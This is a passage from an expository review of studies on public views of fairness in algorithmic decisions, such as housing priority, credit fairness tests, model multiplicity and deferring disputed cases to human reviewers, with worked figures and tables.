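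Suppose the Adams family is at high risk of becoming homeless again within two years whether it gets a shelter stay or transitional housing. The Baker family is at medium risk after a shelter stay but at low risk after transitional housing. Need and benefit conflict here, as they did in the clinic example. Someone who puts the most vulnerable first would give the transitional housing to the Adams family, while someone who wants the best result would give it to the Bakers.

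In the last task of the study, 179 people saw only such forecasts for the households and were not told which goal to pursue. Of these, 94 consistently chose the best results, 67 consistently chose the most vulnerable households, and 18 did neither.

Which goal they followed depended on what they had seen before. The researchers had randomly shown some participants forecasts in earlier tasks.

| | Favoured the best results | Favoured the most vulnerable |
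|---|---|---|
| Had seen no forecasts before | 12 | 23 |
| Had seen forecasts before | 82 | 44 |

About a third of the newcomers favoured results, compared with nearly two thirds of the others. The forecasts seem to have drawn people's attention to results, even though they contained no instruction to prioritise them. So an agency that shows people its risk scores before consulting them about goals may change which goals they choose.

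Forecasts also revealed differences between people. In an earlier task, which gave full descriptions of the households but no forecasts, people who later favoured results and people who later favoured vulnerability both picked the household with the better forecast result in about four cases out of ten. When the descriptions included forecasts, those who favoured results picked that household in nearly seven cases out of ten, and those who favoured vulnerability in fewer than three.

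The study counted the household with the lowest risk after receiving housing as having the "best result", but that isn't necessarily the household that housing would help most. A family at low risk with or without housing would do well and gain nothing from it. With only three risk levels, Kube and colleagues couldn't reliably separate people who wanted good results from people who wanted the greatest improvement.

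In practice, grouping risk into three levels also makes conflict between the two goals look rare, because many households tie. The researchers drew random pairs from records of real households in St. Louis. When risk was recorded as low, medium or high, the two goals led to different choices in only 1.5% of pairs. With exact probabilities, they did so in 33.5% of pairs, and with five households competing for one place, the figure rose to 63%.

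### Writing a fairness test for a credit model

Priorities set out who should come first, whereas a fairness test checks whether a model that is already making decisions treats people acceptably. Specialists usually pick one standard measure and apply it to features such as gender or race. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training wrote their own tests.

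Participants worked on a simple model that sorted loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. The researchers had trained it on records from 1,000 German borrowers, and it was right about 76% of the time. Each session lasted about 95 minutes. Participants looked at sample applications and at how much each feature counted, and described in their own words what fairness meant to them. A researcher then used picture cards to explain eight standard fairness measures, and the participants used a prototype to turn their ideas into tests, which it ran immediately.

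The prototype offered four ways to build a test:

- Participants could pick a standard measure, choose a feature and decide which groups to protect. One person protected both under-25s and over-65s, although specialists working on credit typically protect only the young.
- They could combine several measures, for instance by requiring a model to pass all of them.
- They could write a new measure by choosing a prediction, an actual outcome and any conditions on the applicants.
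- They could set rules for the model's workings, for instance that a feature must have no influence or must count for less than another.

Participants wrote 47 tests in total. When the prototype didn't support an idea, a researcher programmed it on the spot. Participants also set a threshold for how much unfairness they would tolerate, mostly between 0% and 20%.

| Kind of test | Tests | People who wrote one |
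|---|---|---|
| One standard measure | 15 | 8 |
| Several standard measures combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule for how the model works | 18 | 12 |

Of the 15 tests that used a single standard measure, only two looked at age or gender. The others protected people by features such as their type of job. One participant chose a measure called equal opportunity to protect unskilled workers:

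P(rated good | repays, unskilled) = P(rated good | repays, other jobs)

Suppose 100 unskilled workers and 100 other people apply for loans, and 60 of the unskilled workers and 80 of the others would repay. A model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, whatever their job. It passes this test perfectly. But it approves 54 + 8 = 62 unskilled workers and 72 + 4 = 76 others. That is a gap of 14 percentage points under demographic parity, which compares approval rates regardless of who would repay. Someone with a 10% threshold would call the model unfair, while someone with a 20% threshold would call it fair.

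The new measures were often more specific versions of standard ones. One compared foreign workers with other workers, but only among people with short loans who were in fact bad risks. Three people independently came up with the false negative rate, the share of good payers the model wrongly rejects, but applied it to everybody instead of comparing groups.

### Rules about what the model may use

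Two thirds of the participants wrote a rule about how the model should work, and most of these rules banned certain features. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone. Others would allow a feature in the model as long as it didn't contribute. "I think gender should be passed, but it shouldn't contribute," one said.

In a simple model like this one, the two demands lead to the same predictions, because training the model with the weight on gender fixed at zero is equivalent to training it without gender. But if the lender never collects gender, as another participant suggested, nobody can check whether women and men get equal results.

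Banning a feature also doesn't guarantee equal results. One participant required that changing an applicant's gender never change the prediction, and that women and men be rated good equally often. A model that ignores gender meets the first requirement but can fail the second if, say, the women in the records have smaller savings. Correcting that could require treating savings differently for women and men. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that tests can conflict and suggest weighting or ranking them.

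Participants' rules could also conflict. One participant wanted credit history to count for less than savings, while another wanted it to count for more than anything else, and no model can satisfy both. The study shows that people can write usable tests, but because each person worked alone, it doesn't show how a lender would combine them.

People seemed to understand the task. They averaged 89 out of 100 on a quiz about the concepts and rated the overall workload as low, though they found the task mentally demanding. But they had just had an individual lesson on the subject. The researchers had also explained legally protected features and shown how much each feature counted in the model, which may be one reason so many of the tests were about features.

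### Favouring people who have faced discrimination

One idea of fairness is to ignore group membership, and another is to make up for past discrimination by giving its victims some priority. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas on 1,193 people in the United States. About half read about software that recommended job applicants for interviews, and the rest read about software that recommended defendants for release on bail.

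The researchers randomly varied their description of how the software treated people with similar qualifications or criminal records. The "fair" version treated them equally regardless of group. The "affirmative" version favoured groups that had faced discrimination, and the "discriminatory" version favoured groups that had been privileged. A control group received no description of this treatment. The descriptions didn't name any groups or use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory".

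People rated equal treatment above both affirmative and discriminatory favouritism on fairness, trust, objectivity and support, in hiring and in bail decisions. They preferred the affirmative kind to the discriminatory kind in hiring, but rated the two about equally badly in bail decisions.

Groups disagreed, however, about the affirmative version. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it about as poorly as discrimination. In bail decisions, the significant difference was by race, with white participants rating it lower than others did. Even so, the groups agreed much more than they differed. The type of software accounted for roughly 14% to 24% of the variation in ratings, and its interaction with politics or race for only 2% to 3%.

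Lima and colleagues attribute the split to different beliefs about who has been marginalised. When asked to name such groups, 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities, 23% mentioned women or men, and 16% mentioned people on low incomes. Liberals named more kinds of group, and in the bail study white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, since politics could influence both answers. Telling participants that hiring or bail had been systematically unjust made no measurable difference to their ratings.

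The affirmative version in the study applied only to choices between similar candidates. People might judge a rule more harshly if it put a less qualified applicant first, or more favourably if it named a group they thought deserved help.

### The same feature in different decisions

Whether age should count depends on the decision. Most people who proposed attributes for allocating kidneys wanted age to count, whereas some participants asked about credit wanted it to have no influence. The two views are compatible. A young patient may gain more years from a kidney, or have a stronger claim because they have lived fewer, and neither reason applies to a loan. So a designer can't take a list of acceptable features from one decision and use it for another.

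Support for equal treatment is similarly limited. People wanted employers and courts to ignore group membership, but few respondents asked about kidney allocation wanted to ignore drinking. People may accept unequal treatment based on things they think a person could have controlled, or that affect how well the good will be used. In the credit study, however, some participants protected people with more than two dependents, even though having dependents can affect someone's ability to repay.

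People also often wanted to combine goals, as the groups did when they chose a high average with a guaranteed minimum. In the organ network's lung exercise, most of the public wanted urgency and survival to count equally. The exception is the homelessness study, in which nearly everyone stuck to one goal. This may be because participants had to choose between two households, which doesn't allow a compromise the way setting weights does.

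Few of these people were decision subjects. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants were, in a small way, because the rule determined their pay. The kidney and homelessness respondents were members of the public imagining someone else's case. The credit participants fall in between, because 12 of the 18 had been granted a loan before but the model never assessed any of them. One, an immigrant, wanted protection against bias over nationality or race, having once been turned down by a lender for that reason. Most of the others tried to imagine what might happen to other people.

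People who imagine a case may miss what those who live with it would notice. In the organ network's kidney exercise, patients and transplant professionals gave the highest priority to patients who could no longer have dialysis. Neither Freedman and colleagues nor McElfresh and colleagues included dialysis among the attributes they used.

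## What people propose when two equally good models disagree

The clinic's two models were right about past patients equally often, but one gave a place to Ben and the other gave it to Dev. The people who wrote fairness tests for a credit model worked with a single model, so they never faced this problem. Meyer and colleagues asked 358 adults in the United States about it, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

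### Eight decisions and a lesson about cats and dogs

Meyer and colleagues wanted to know whether people's answers depend on the kind of decision. In a preliminary survey, 199 people each rated and ranked four of 18 scenarios on how much was at stake and whether the decisions could be objectively right or wrong. The researchers then picked eight scenarios that covered every combination of high or low stakes, high or low uncertainty, and reward or punishment. Tumour detection counts as a reward because the patients the AI picks out get further tests. They dropped college admissions and eligibility for benefits, two standard examples of allocation, because people found the descriptions unclear or unrealistic.

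| Task | What happens to people the AI picks | Stakes | Uncertainty | Safeguard in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan | More check-ups and health advice | High | High | Doctors can override the AI |
| Job probation | Probation at work | High | High | A human reviews the probation before anyone loses their job |
| Tumour detection | Further tests | High | Low | Doctors can override the AI |
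| Tax audit | An audit | High | Low | A human investigates before any penalty |
| Seat upgrade | A first-class seat | Low | High | Passengers can decline |
| Rebooking | A different flight | Low | High | Passengers can take a refund or another route |
| App access | Early access to discounts | Low | Low | None |
| Review removal | The site deletes their review | Low | Low | The writer can post again |

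The main survey began with a short lesson that illustrated multiplicity with two AIs. Each labelled four out of five pictures of cats and dogs correctly, but they got different pictures wrong. Respondents read that this happens often in AI and can matter when predictions affect people. They then had two chances to pick the right definition of multiplicity from four. The correct answer used almost the same words as the lesson, so respondents could pick it without thinking much about the idea. The researchers excluded people who failed twice or missed several attention checks.

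Each respondent then read about one of the eight tasks, with 43 to 46 people per task. They learned that the organisation had compared the AI's choices with those of human experts and that the two agreed most of the time. They rated how fair the AI seemed, then learned that a second AI agreed with the experts just as often, but that the two AIs agreed with each other less. The researchers asked them to explain in their own words how the organisation should decide when the AIs disagreed, and then to rate the AI's fairness again. Respondents saw a list of five or six remedies only after this second rating, and then chose between pairs of them.

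### What people suggested before they saw any options

| Proposal | Answers |
|---|---|
| Let a human decide | 244 |
| Give the person the favourable outcome | 21 |
| Keep the original model's decision | 19 |
| Apply a specific rule | 17 |
| Build a more complex model | 14 |
| Choose at random | 10 |
| Give the person the unfavourable outcome | 9 |
| Ask the decision subject | 6 |
| Unclear | 31 |
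| Not sure | 4 |

The entries add up to 375, more than the number of respondents, because Meyer and colleagues counted each answer in every category it mentioned. For example, someone who wrote that the hospital should run the extra tests and have a doctor look at the scan would count twice.

About two thirds of respondents, and three quarters of those whose answers the researchers could classify, named a human. The proportion ranged from 84% for tumour detection (38 of 45 people) to 48% for seat upgrades (22 of 46). It was 81% for care plans and for job probation, 78% for review removal, just over 60% for rebooking and for app access, and 51% for tax audits. Meyer and colleagues write that most people named a human in every task, but for seat upgrades this is true only if the five unclear or unsure answers are left out.

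In tasks where fewer people wanted a human to decide, the others split among several alternatives. For seat upgrades, five people each wanted to keep the original model, use a more complex one, or choose at random. For tax audits, seven would not have audited the taxpayer, and three would have audited everyone the models disagreed about. Another nine people were unsure or gave unclear answers about audits, the most for any task.

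Respondents gave these answers before seeing the list of remedies, so the answers are the survey's best evidence of what people think of unprompted. But they contain very little detail. The minimum length was only eight characters, and "let a doctor decide" leaves open which doctor, with what information, and whether the doctor would know what each model had predicted.

### Asking the person, or writing a rule

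The researchers had not planned for two of the proposals and did not include them in the later choices. Six people wanted the organisation to ask the person concerned, for instance how a passenger felt about changing flights. Five of them were answering about airlines and one about care plans.

The idea of asking the people affected came up mostly for airlines, which makes sense because passengers know how much they would mind a later flight, while the models can only guess. If one passenger is in no hurry, asking solves the problem and nobody loses. Asking helps less with medical scans and tax audits. A patient can't tell whether a scan shows a tumour, although they can say whether they would want more tests when two models disagree, and a taxpayer who has cheated has good reason to say that no audit is needed.

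Asking applicants what they want is also less useful when the good is scarce. Ben and Dev would probably both say they wanted the home visits. The clinic might still learn something missing from its records, such as that Dev's daughter has just moved in to look after him. But because the records wouldn't confirm it, the clinic would have to check what applicants said, and people who are good at describing their troubles would have an advantage.

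The other idea was to write a specific rule for the disputed cases. Of the 17 people who suggested one, 12 were answering about airlines or the app. Meyer and colleagues don't list the rules, but their seat-upgrade scenario includes loyalty status, ticket price and check-in time, so an obvious example would be giving the seat to whoever checked in first.

A rule like this is another, much simpler model. It may predict no better than a coin toss which passenger the airline's staff would have chosen. But a passenger can check it, and the airline has to defend it openly instead of relying on whichever model an analyst happened to keep. The disadvantage is that it favours the same kind of person every time. If the clinic settled every dispute by date of application, people who were slow to hear about the programme would lose every time, whereas two models that differ by accident may spread their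 mistakes across different people.

Meyer and colleagues themselves come close to this proposal. They suggest that where models disagree about a large share of people, an organisation might give up machine learning and use public guidelines that people can understand. Somebody would then have to decide what the guidelines say, which would bring back the disagreements over goals and weights.

### Choosing between remedies

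In the last part of the survey, each respondent chose between two randomly drawn remedies eight times. A remedy's score is the share of its comparisons that it won, so it would score 50% if people chose at random. Meyer and colleagues state the highest and lowest scores, and the other four can be calculated from the differences they report.

| Remedy when the models disagree | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
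| Let a human expert decide | 79.5% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | about 60% |
| Give the favourable outcome | about 58% |
| Keep the original model's decision | about 42% |
| Give the unfavourable outcome | about 33% |
| Choose at random | 27.9% |

Respondents had to pick one of the two remedies even if they disliked both, so these scores do not measure support. The score for random choice, for example, doesn't mean that 28% of people want lotteries. Part of that score comes from comparisons with the unfavourable outcome, which was about equally unpopular. The score for the favourable outcome comes from fewer tasks, because the researchers left that remedy out where it was impossible, such as when first-class seats were limited.

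Some remedies looked more popular when people chose from the list than they had in the open answers. Only 14 people had suggested building a more complex model, fewer than had wanted to keep the original one, but it ranked second among the listed options. People may have liked the idea without having thought of it themselves, or they may have assumed that a more complex model must be more accurate. However, Meyer and colleagues point out that combining models to remove disagreement often improves accuracy only a little and can hide the disagreement from people.

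Participants chose a human 10 percentage points more often in high-stakes tasks than in low-stakes ones, and chose the unfavourable outcome 17 points less often. Uncertainty had no reliable effect on the preferences the researchers had made predictions about.

People preferred the favourable outcome more in reward tasks than in punishment tasks. They preferred the unfavourable outcome more in punishment tasks, by 18 points. In both kinds of task, they leaned towards acting if either model picked someone out, whether that meant a medical test or an audit. They may have thought that missing a tumour or a tax fraud is worse than checking someone needlessly. But this is a guess, since respondents didn't give reasons for their choices, and the 18-point difference comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

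Neither education nor experience with AI significantly affected which remedies people preferred. Respondents under 35 liked the more complex model somewhat more than older people did, and older people liked the favourable outcome more. These differences were small, and with so many possible comparisons, some would appear by chance.

Each remedy also came with either no drawback or a small one, such as five dollars on every airline ticket or 15 more minutes' wait to see a doctor. Overall, people chose remedies without a drawback 22.5 points more often. For tumour detection, care plans and job probation, the difference was too small to be statistically significant, so people may mind small drawbacks less when a decision is serious.

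The researchers assigned the costs at random, so respondents often saw a human decision-maker offered at no cost, which an employer could rarely do. A cost of this size would probably not have made people prefer a random choice, which trailed the human by 51 points. But the human led the more complex model by only 19 points, so an airline might get a close vote if it asked passengers to choose between the model at no cost and a human who would make their tickets more expensive.

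### Why the fairness ratings hardly moved

Experts have treated multiplicity as a serious fairness problem. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask how anyone can justify giving a person a bad outcome when an equally accurate model would have given them a better one. Meyer and colleagues therefore expected respondents to rate an AI as less fair once they knew that another model was equally good. On average, the ratings did not change, regardless of the stakes, the uncertainty or the framing.

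The average combines four statements, which respondents rated from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Two were about outcomes: that the AI would make good decisions, and that it would make fair ones. Agreement with these fell by 0.122 points. The other two were that using AI was appropriate here, and that the respondent would feel comfortable with the organisation using AI to make a decision about them. Agreement with these rose by 0.131 points, so the overall average barely changed.

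Both changes are small. A fall of 0.122 is equivalent to one person in eight moving down a single step while everyone else stays the same. But the difference between the two changes is statistically clear, and it does not fit the experts' focus on procedure. Respondents became slightly more doubtful about the outcomes and slightly more comfortable with the use of AI.

The order of the questions may explain part of this. Just before the second rating, respondents had described how the organisation should settle disagreements, and most had wanted a human to do it. Someone who pictures a doctor handling the difficult scans can reasonably expect the AI itself to make worse decisions and still think it appropriate for the hospital to use it. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group who rated the AI again without first proposing a remedy. They would also have needed a group who rated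 it twice without hearing about the second model, since people may view an idea more favourably after thinking about it for longer.

Respondents also gave their first rating after the lesson on cats and dogs and after reading that multiplicity was common, so anyone troubled by the general idea could already have rated the AI lower. The comparison therefore shows only how people reacted to learning that this particular AI had an equally good alternative.

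Meyer and colleagues offer three explanations of their own. The first is that the experts are wrong, or at least exaggerate. The second is that people may see the risk as real but minor compared with, say, having no explanation and no way to appeal. The third is that arbitrary decisions may be unfair only when they shut a person out everywhere, as the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have argued. An applicant whom one employer rejects for an odd reason can try another, unless every employer uses the same software. Most of the survey's scenarios involved a single hospital, company or airline, so respondents had little reason to think about being shut out everywhere.

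This explanation is hard to reconcile with the later choices. Keeping the original was the simplest option for anyone who saw nothing wrong with relying on one of two equally good models, but people chose it in only about 42% of comparisons. They could have preferred another remedy without thinking the original unfair, but the low score suggests that many did see a problem with it.

The survey gives little support to another possible explanation, that respondents didn't know enough about AI to recognise the problem. Ratings changed by similar amounts among people with and without a degree, and among people who did and didn't use AI at work or school. People who took longer over the survey became very slightly more favourable. This evidence isn't decisive, because people can use a chatbot at work without learning how developers choose between models.

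More teaching might not have made people more critical. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants judged a model that its designers knew was unfair. Those in the two groups that received the most explanation were the most likely to call it fair and the worst at noticing what was wrong. But the experiment concerned explanations of a model's predictions, and a lesson about what can go wrong with AI might work differently.

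The remaining explanation is that the survey failed to capture what people thought. Multiplicity is hard to grasp from one page, and respondents knew little else about the systems they were rating. None of the four statements directly addressed whether it is fair for a person's result to depend on which of two equally good models an organisation picked. The statements Meyer and colleagues classed as procedural were about whether to use AI at all, and a respondent could approve of using AI but still object to how the organisation had chosen its model.

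### Why a human was such a natural answer

The preference for human decisions is the survey's strongest result, but the way the researchers described the tasks probably inflated it. In every scenario, the organisation had tested its AI by checking how often it agreed with human experts, which made the experts the standard of correctness.

Suppose two models each agree with the doctors about 90 of 100 patients, and disagree with each other about 12. The answer is always yes or no, so exactly one model matches the doctors on each of those 12 patients. If the doctors decide all 12, the system agrees with them on 96 patients. Keeping either model leaves the figure at 90, and tossing a coin gives 90 on average. No remedy can beat the doctors on the disputed cases, because their answers count as correct by definition.

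Many allocation rules aren't like this. The clinic can eventually check its predictions against hospital records, so a nurse who chooses between Ben and Dev can turn out to be wrong, just as a model can. Respondents might have been less keen on having a human decide if they had read that both models were right about 80% of past patients and the nurses about 70%.

The descriptions also make it hard to interpret the effect of stakes. In all four high-stakes tasks, respondents read that a human could override the AI or would review the case before anything serious happened. The low-stakes descriptions mentioned no such person. People may have named a human more often for tumours than for seat upgrades partly because the tumour description already mentioned a doctor. That can't be the whole reason, because only half of respondents named a human in the tax task, which mentioned a human investigator,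 while more than three quarters did in the review task, which didn't.

Meyer and colleagues also did not ask who should decide when the models agree. Some respondents may have wanted a human to make every decision, in which case we can learn little about multiplicity from their answers. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) gives some idea of how strong this general preference is. The researchers asked people in Britain whether a public servant or an AI should decide welfare claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). When both were equally fast and accurate, the average answer was 45.4, a mild preference for the human. If people feel similarly about the eight tasks, this preference would explain only part of the result. Telling some participants that claimants could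 ask for redress after an unfair rejection made no clear difference to their answers.

### Imagining that the decision is about you

Meyer and colleagues describe their respondents as decision subjects because AI increasingly makes decisions about everyone, but nobody in the survey was actually waiting for a scan result or an audit letter. The researchers expect people to rate an AI as less fair if they learn that the two models disagreed about them personally. They did not test this, to keep the experiment simple, but they recommend testing it.

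The welfare study suggests that asking other people to imagine a claimant's view is a poor substitute for asking claimants. Dong and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to let an AI decide claims faster if it also wrongly rejected more people. In a representative American sample, welfare recipients were less willing than others, by about 6 points out of 100 on average. Another group of non-claimants, asked to answer as they thought a claimant would, overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points.

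In Britain, Dong and colleagues paid participants for accurate guesses, but non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits before made no detectable difference. Claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly.

These gaps are modest, and they concern speed and accuracy rather than disputes between models. A gap of similar size would not overturn a result as lopsided as 79.5%, but it could matter for closer results, such as whether people prefer the favourable outcome to a more complex model. The fairness ratings moved so little that a small difference between real and imagined decision subjects could also change the conclusion about them.

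### Choosing the fairest model

The list of remedies did not include searching the equally accurate models for the one that treats groups most fairly, although computer scientists often recommend this. Singh and Castillo point out that a model picked at random from the good ones may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory of them. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes techniques for finding the fairest of these models once somebody has chosen a measure of fairness.

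Meyer and colleagues left this remedy out because there is no agreed measure. Laypeople don't agree on one either. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, asked visitors to a music website to help design a model that predicts who has public health cover. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether to compare racial groups by the share of covered people whom the model correctly identifies, or by how often the model is right when it predicts that someone has cover.

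People's idea of the fairest model also depends on what they know about the data. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) reports a study in which 85 people judged models for an imaginary medical decision. Participants preferred equal outcomes when the models worked equally well for each group, or when they had no information about how well the models worked for each group. When performance differed between groups, especially in a way that matched gaps in the training data, participants considered it fairer to preserve the differences.

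The researchers could still have offered the remedy with a definition, such as keeping whichever model approves women and men at the most similar rates. The organisation would then be using a single model, as it does when it ignores multiplicity, and either Ben or Dev would still lose his place, but the organisation could tell him why it chose that model. Respondents who rejected "use the original model's decision" were rejecting a choice made without a reason, and Meyer and colleagues accept that people might tolerate a single model if its developers justified using it.

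### How others have used the survey

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since its publication in April 2025, with or without these changes. The related studies from 2025 and 2026 test other questions, such as how people define fairness or how well they imagine a claimant's position.

*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) overstates the survey's results, citing it for the claim that stakeholders routinely see arbitrary differences between models as "fundamentally unfair". Respondents disliked two ways of dealing with such differences, ignoring them and choosing at random, but their overall fairness ratings did not fall.

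*When the Stakes are High, Do Machine Learning Models Make Fair Decisions?*, a summary from UC San Diego, where one of the researchers works, omits the unchanged ratings. It recommends that developers examine a wider range of models and that humans settle the disagreements, especially when the stakes are high. Respondents did ask for this, but they had no information about how often a doctor, manager or tax inspector would be right about the disputed cases. Researchers have only begun to study how reviewers respond to disputed predictions, for example in the college admissions experiment *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

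## Passing disputed cases to a human: what the favourite proposal does

Most people in the survey wanted a human to decide when two equally good models disagree, but few said how this should work. Meyer and colleagues point out that papers proposing that a model abstain, or decline to give a prediction, also rarely explain what happens next. A bank that takes no action on a loan application has in effect refused it, so abstaining helps an applicant only if someone then takes up the case.

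### How deferral works

At the clinic, the analyst would train several models on the same records, changing only something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. Each model then assesses every applicant. If enough models agree, the clinic uses their answer. Otherwise the software gives no answer, and a nurse reads the file, decides and writes down the reasons. A refused applicant can then dispute those reasons, and the clinic can check whether its nurses treat similar cases alike.

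Somebody has to decide how much the models must agree before the software gives an answer. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a statistical test. The software counts the models' votes and calculates the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. It gives the majority's answer only if that probability is 5% or less.

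| Models | Smallest majority that passes | Chance of a split at least this uneven from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 6.3%, even if all five agree |
| 10 | 9 | 2.1% |
| 15 | 12 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 15 | 4.1% |

For any applicant, such an ensemble has at most a 5% chance of contradicting the answer most possible models would give. This makes the answers consistent, but most of the possible models may still be wrong about that person.

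Black and colleagues tried the method on seven datasets. For 57% of the people in a small set of German credit records, at least two of 24 single models gave different answers. On the other six datasets, the figure was between 4% and 10%. With ensembles of ten or more models, no two ensembles gave the same person opposite answers. Ensembles of 20 abstained on 16.5% of the German cases and on 1.4% to 3.6% of the others.

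Their accuracy figures also show how hard the leftover cases are. An ordinary majority vote of 20 models was right on about 74.7% of the German cases. The ensembles that could abstain answered 66.4% of all cases correctly and abstained on 16.5%. The difference in correct answers, 8.3 percentage points, is about half of that 16.5%, so the majority vote was right only about half the time on the cases where the ensembles abstained.

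Counting votes ignores how confident each model's prediction is. If the cut-off is 50%, two models that put Ben's risk at 49% and 51% produce the same split vote as two that put it at 10% and 90%. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) criticises measures based on votes alone for discarding this information. A clinic short of nurses could use the confidence levels to decide which files its nurses should read first.

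### The work for 10,000 cases

Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 yes-or-no cases a year with two equally accurate models, and passes every case on which they disagree to a human reviewer. A reviewer takes half an hour per file and completes 12 files a day, 220 days a year.

| | 5% disputed | 40% disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Files to review | 500 | 4,000 |
| Hours of review | 250 | 2,000 |
| New files per working day | 2.3 | 18.2 |
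| Disputed cases either model gets right | 250 | 2,000 |
| Disputed cases a reviewer gets right, at 70% accuracy | 350 | 2,800 |
| Gain in overall accuracy | 1 point | 8 points |

Both rates are realistic. Black and colleagues found disagreement of around 5% on several datasets, while the COMPAS figures are around 40% or higher.

Two equally accurate models are each right on half the cases where they disagree, so a reviewer who is right more than half the time improves on them. At 70% accuracy, each extra correct decision takes two and a half hours of work in both columns. If reviewers hurry and their accuracy falls to 55%, each one takes ten hours.

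The office also has to keep up with new files. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the condition for a stable queue:

cases per day × share deferred < reviewers × files each can review per day

If the office defers 5% of cases, one reviewer can easily keep up. If it defers 40%, the reviewer receives 18 files a day and finishes 12, so about 1,360 people are still waiting at the end of the year. The office can hire a second reviewer, or it can accept weaker agreement between models so that it defers no more than 26% of cases. Under the second option, whether someone gets a human decision depends partly on the staff budget.

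The share of cases deferred to a human doesn't measure how well anyone handles them. *READY or Not* (2026), on testing AI agents for businesses, makes this point and evaluates the human review as part of the system. To do the same, the benefits office would check the reviewers' decisions against later outcomes, as it does for the models.

### Using an ensemble first

An office can reduce the number of disputed cases before any reach a reviewer. Cooper and colleagues first tried a rule under which at least 87 of 101 models had to agree. With random forests, this would have left almost half the COMPAS cases undecided. They then tried a two-stage version, in which each voter is an ensemble that has already taken a majority vote.

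Suppose 65% of all the models the clinic could train would give Ben a place. Two single models would disagree about him 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 46%, of the time. But two independently drawn groups of 101 models would almost always both have a majority in his favour, so his case would no longer need to go to a nurse. If the possible models were evenly split on someone, the two groups would still often disagree.

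The two-stage version abstains less but makes more mistakes. On a standard set of American census records, single models were wrong on 17% of cases on average. The one-stage ensemble was wrong on 8% of the cases it answered, and the two-stage version on 14%. Single models were wrong on nearly 40% of the cases the one-stage ensemble declined to answer, so answering more of them was bound to raise the error rate. The one-stage ensemble also abstained more often for men than for women. The second stage largely corrected this gap. Cooper and colleagues rarely found such gaps between groups in other data.

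Lockfisch and colleagues studied larger models and ensembles in their 1,500 medical networks. They compared a network with 5.3 million adjustable numbers with a similar one that had 19.5 million. On eye scans and breast ultrasound, the larger network was about 4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 10 and 13 points. On the other three kinds of image, accuracy and agreement both changed by less than a point. Even so, about 5% of the chest X-rays switched between agreed and disputed, so the disputes affected different patients although their total number hardly changed.

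They grouped the networks into ensembles of two, five and ten and accepted an answer only if it was unanimous. Ensembles of ten were more consistent than single networks in 18 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network design. The gains were mostly small, such as from 95.9% to 97.5% for one design on abdominal scans. Both exceptions were in breast ultrasound, which had only 156 test images. Adding networks leads to more abstentions under a unanimity rule, but it led to fewer under Black and colleagues' test, because a smaller majority is enough when there are more votes. On the German credit records, going from 10 models to 20 cut abstentions from 29% to 16.5%.

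Another way to reduce disputes is to correct the models. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested a procedure that finds groups of past cases where two models' predicted risks differ widely. Suppose one model gave 200 patients an average risk of 60%, the other gave them 30%, and 56% of them went to hospital. The second model was further off, so the procedure raises its predictions for this group by 26 points. It repeats this until few wide differences remain, and each correction reduces the corrected model's average squared error. On five public datasets, the pairs of models ended up nearly identical. But the procedure needs recorded outcomes and fairly large groups, and it corrects only a group's average, so it can't identify which of the 200 patients will go to hospital.

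A sensible compromise is to use an ensemble first and pass a case to a human only if it remains disputed. The office should still keep the vote counts, so that someone who appeals can show that the models were divided.

No version of this proposal catches mistakes that all the models share. Lockfisch and colleagues found X-rays that their networks consistently misread, and an ensemble would never pass those to a doctor because the networks would agree. The clinic has the same problem, since both its models wrongly refuse Farid and accept Carla. A nurse who sees only the disputed cases must choose between Ben and Dev for the last place. Both need it, so even a perfect nurse does no better than either model unless she can reopen Carla's case.

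### Whether the choice of model reaches the applicant

Deferral is also less useful if reviewers follow whichever score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a field experiment that tested this at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores and was receiving more applications. It gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the predicted chance of admission.

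The researchers built two models in the same way, training one on the previous year's decisions and the other on those of the previous two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, or 73.2%. Across all applicants, the scores differed by about one and a half points on average. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from.

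If officers follow the score, applicants should do better when the draw picks the model that rates them more favourably. The researchers could test this without deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model.

| Applicants with two different scores | Number | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
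| First model scored them higher | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.29 |
| Second model scored them higher | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.56 |
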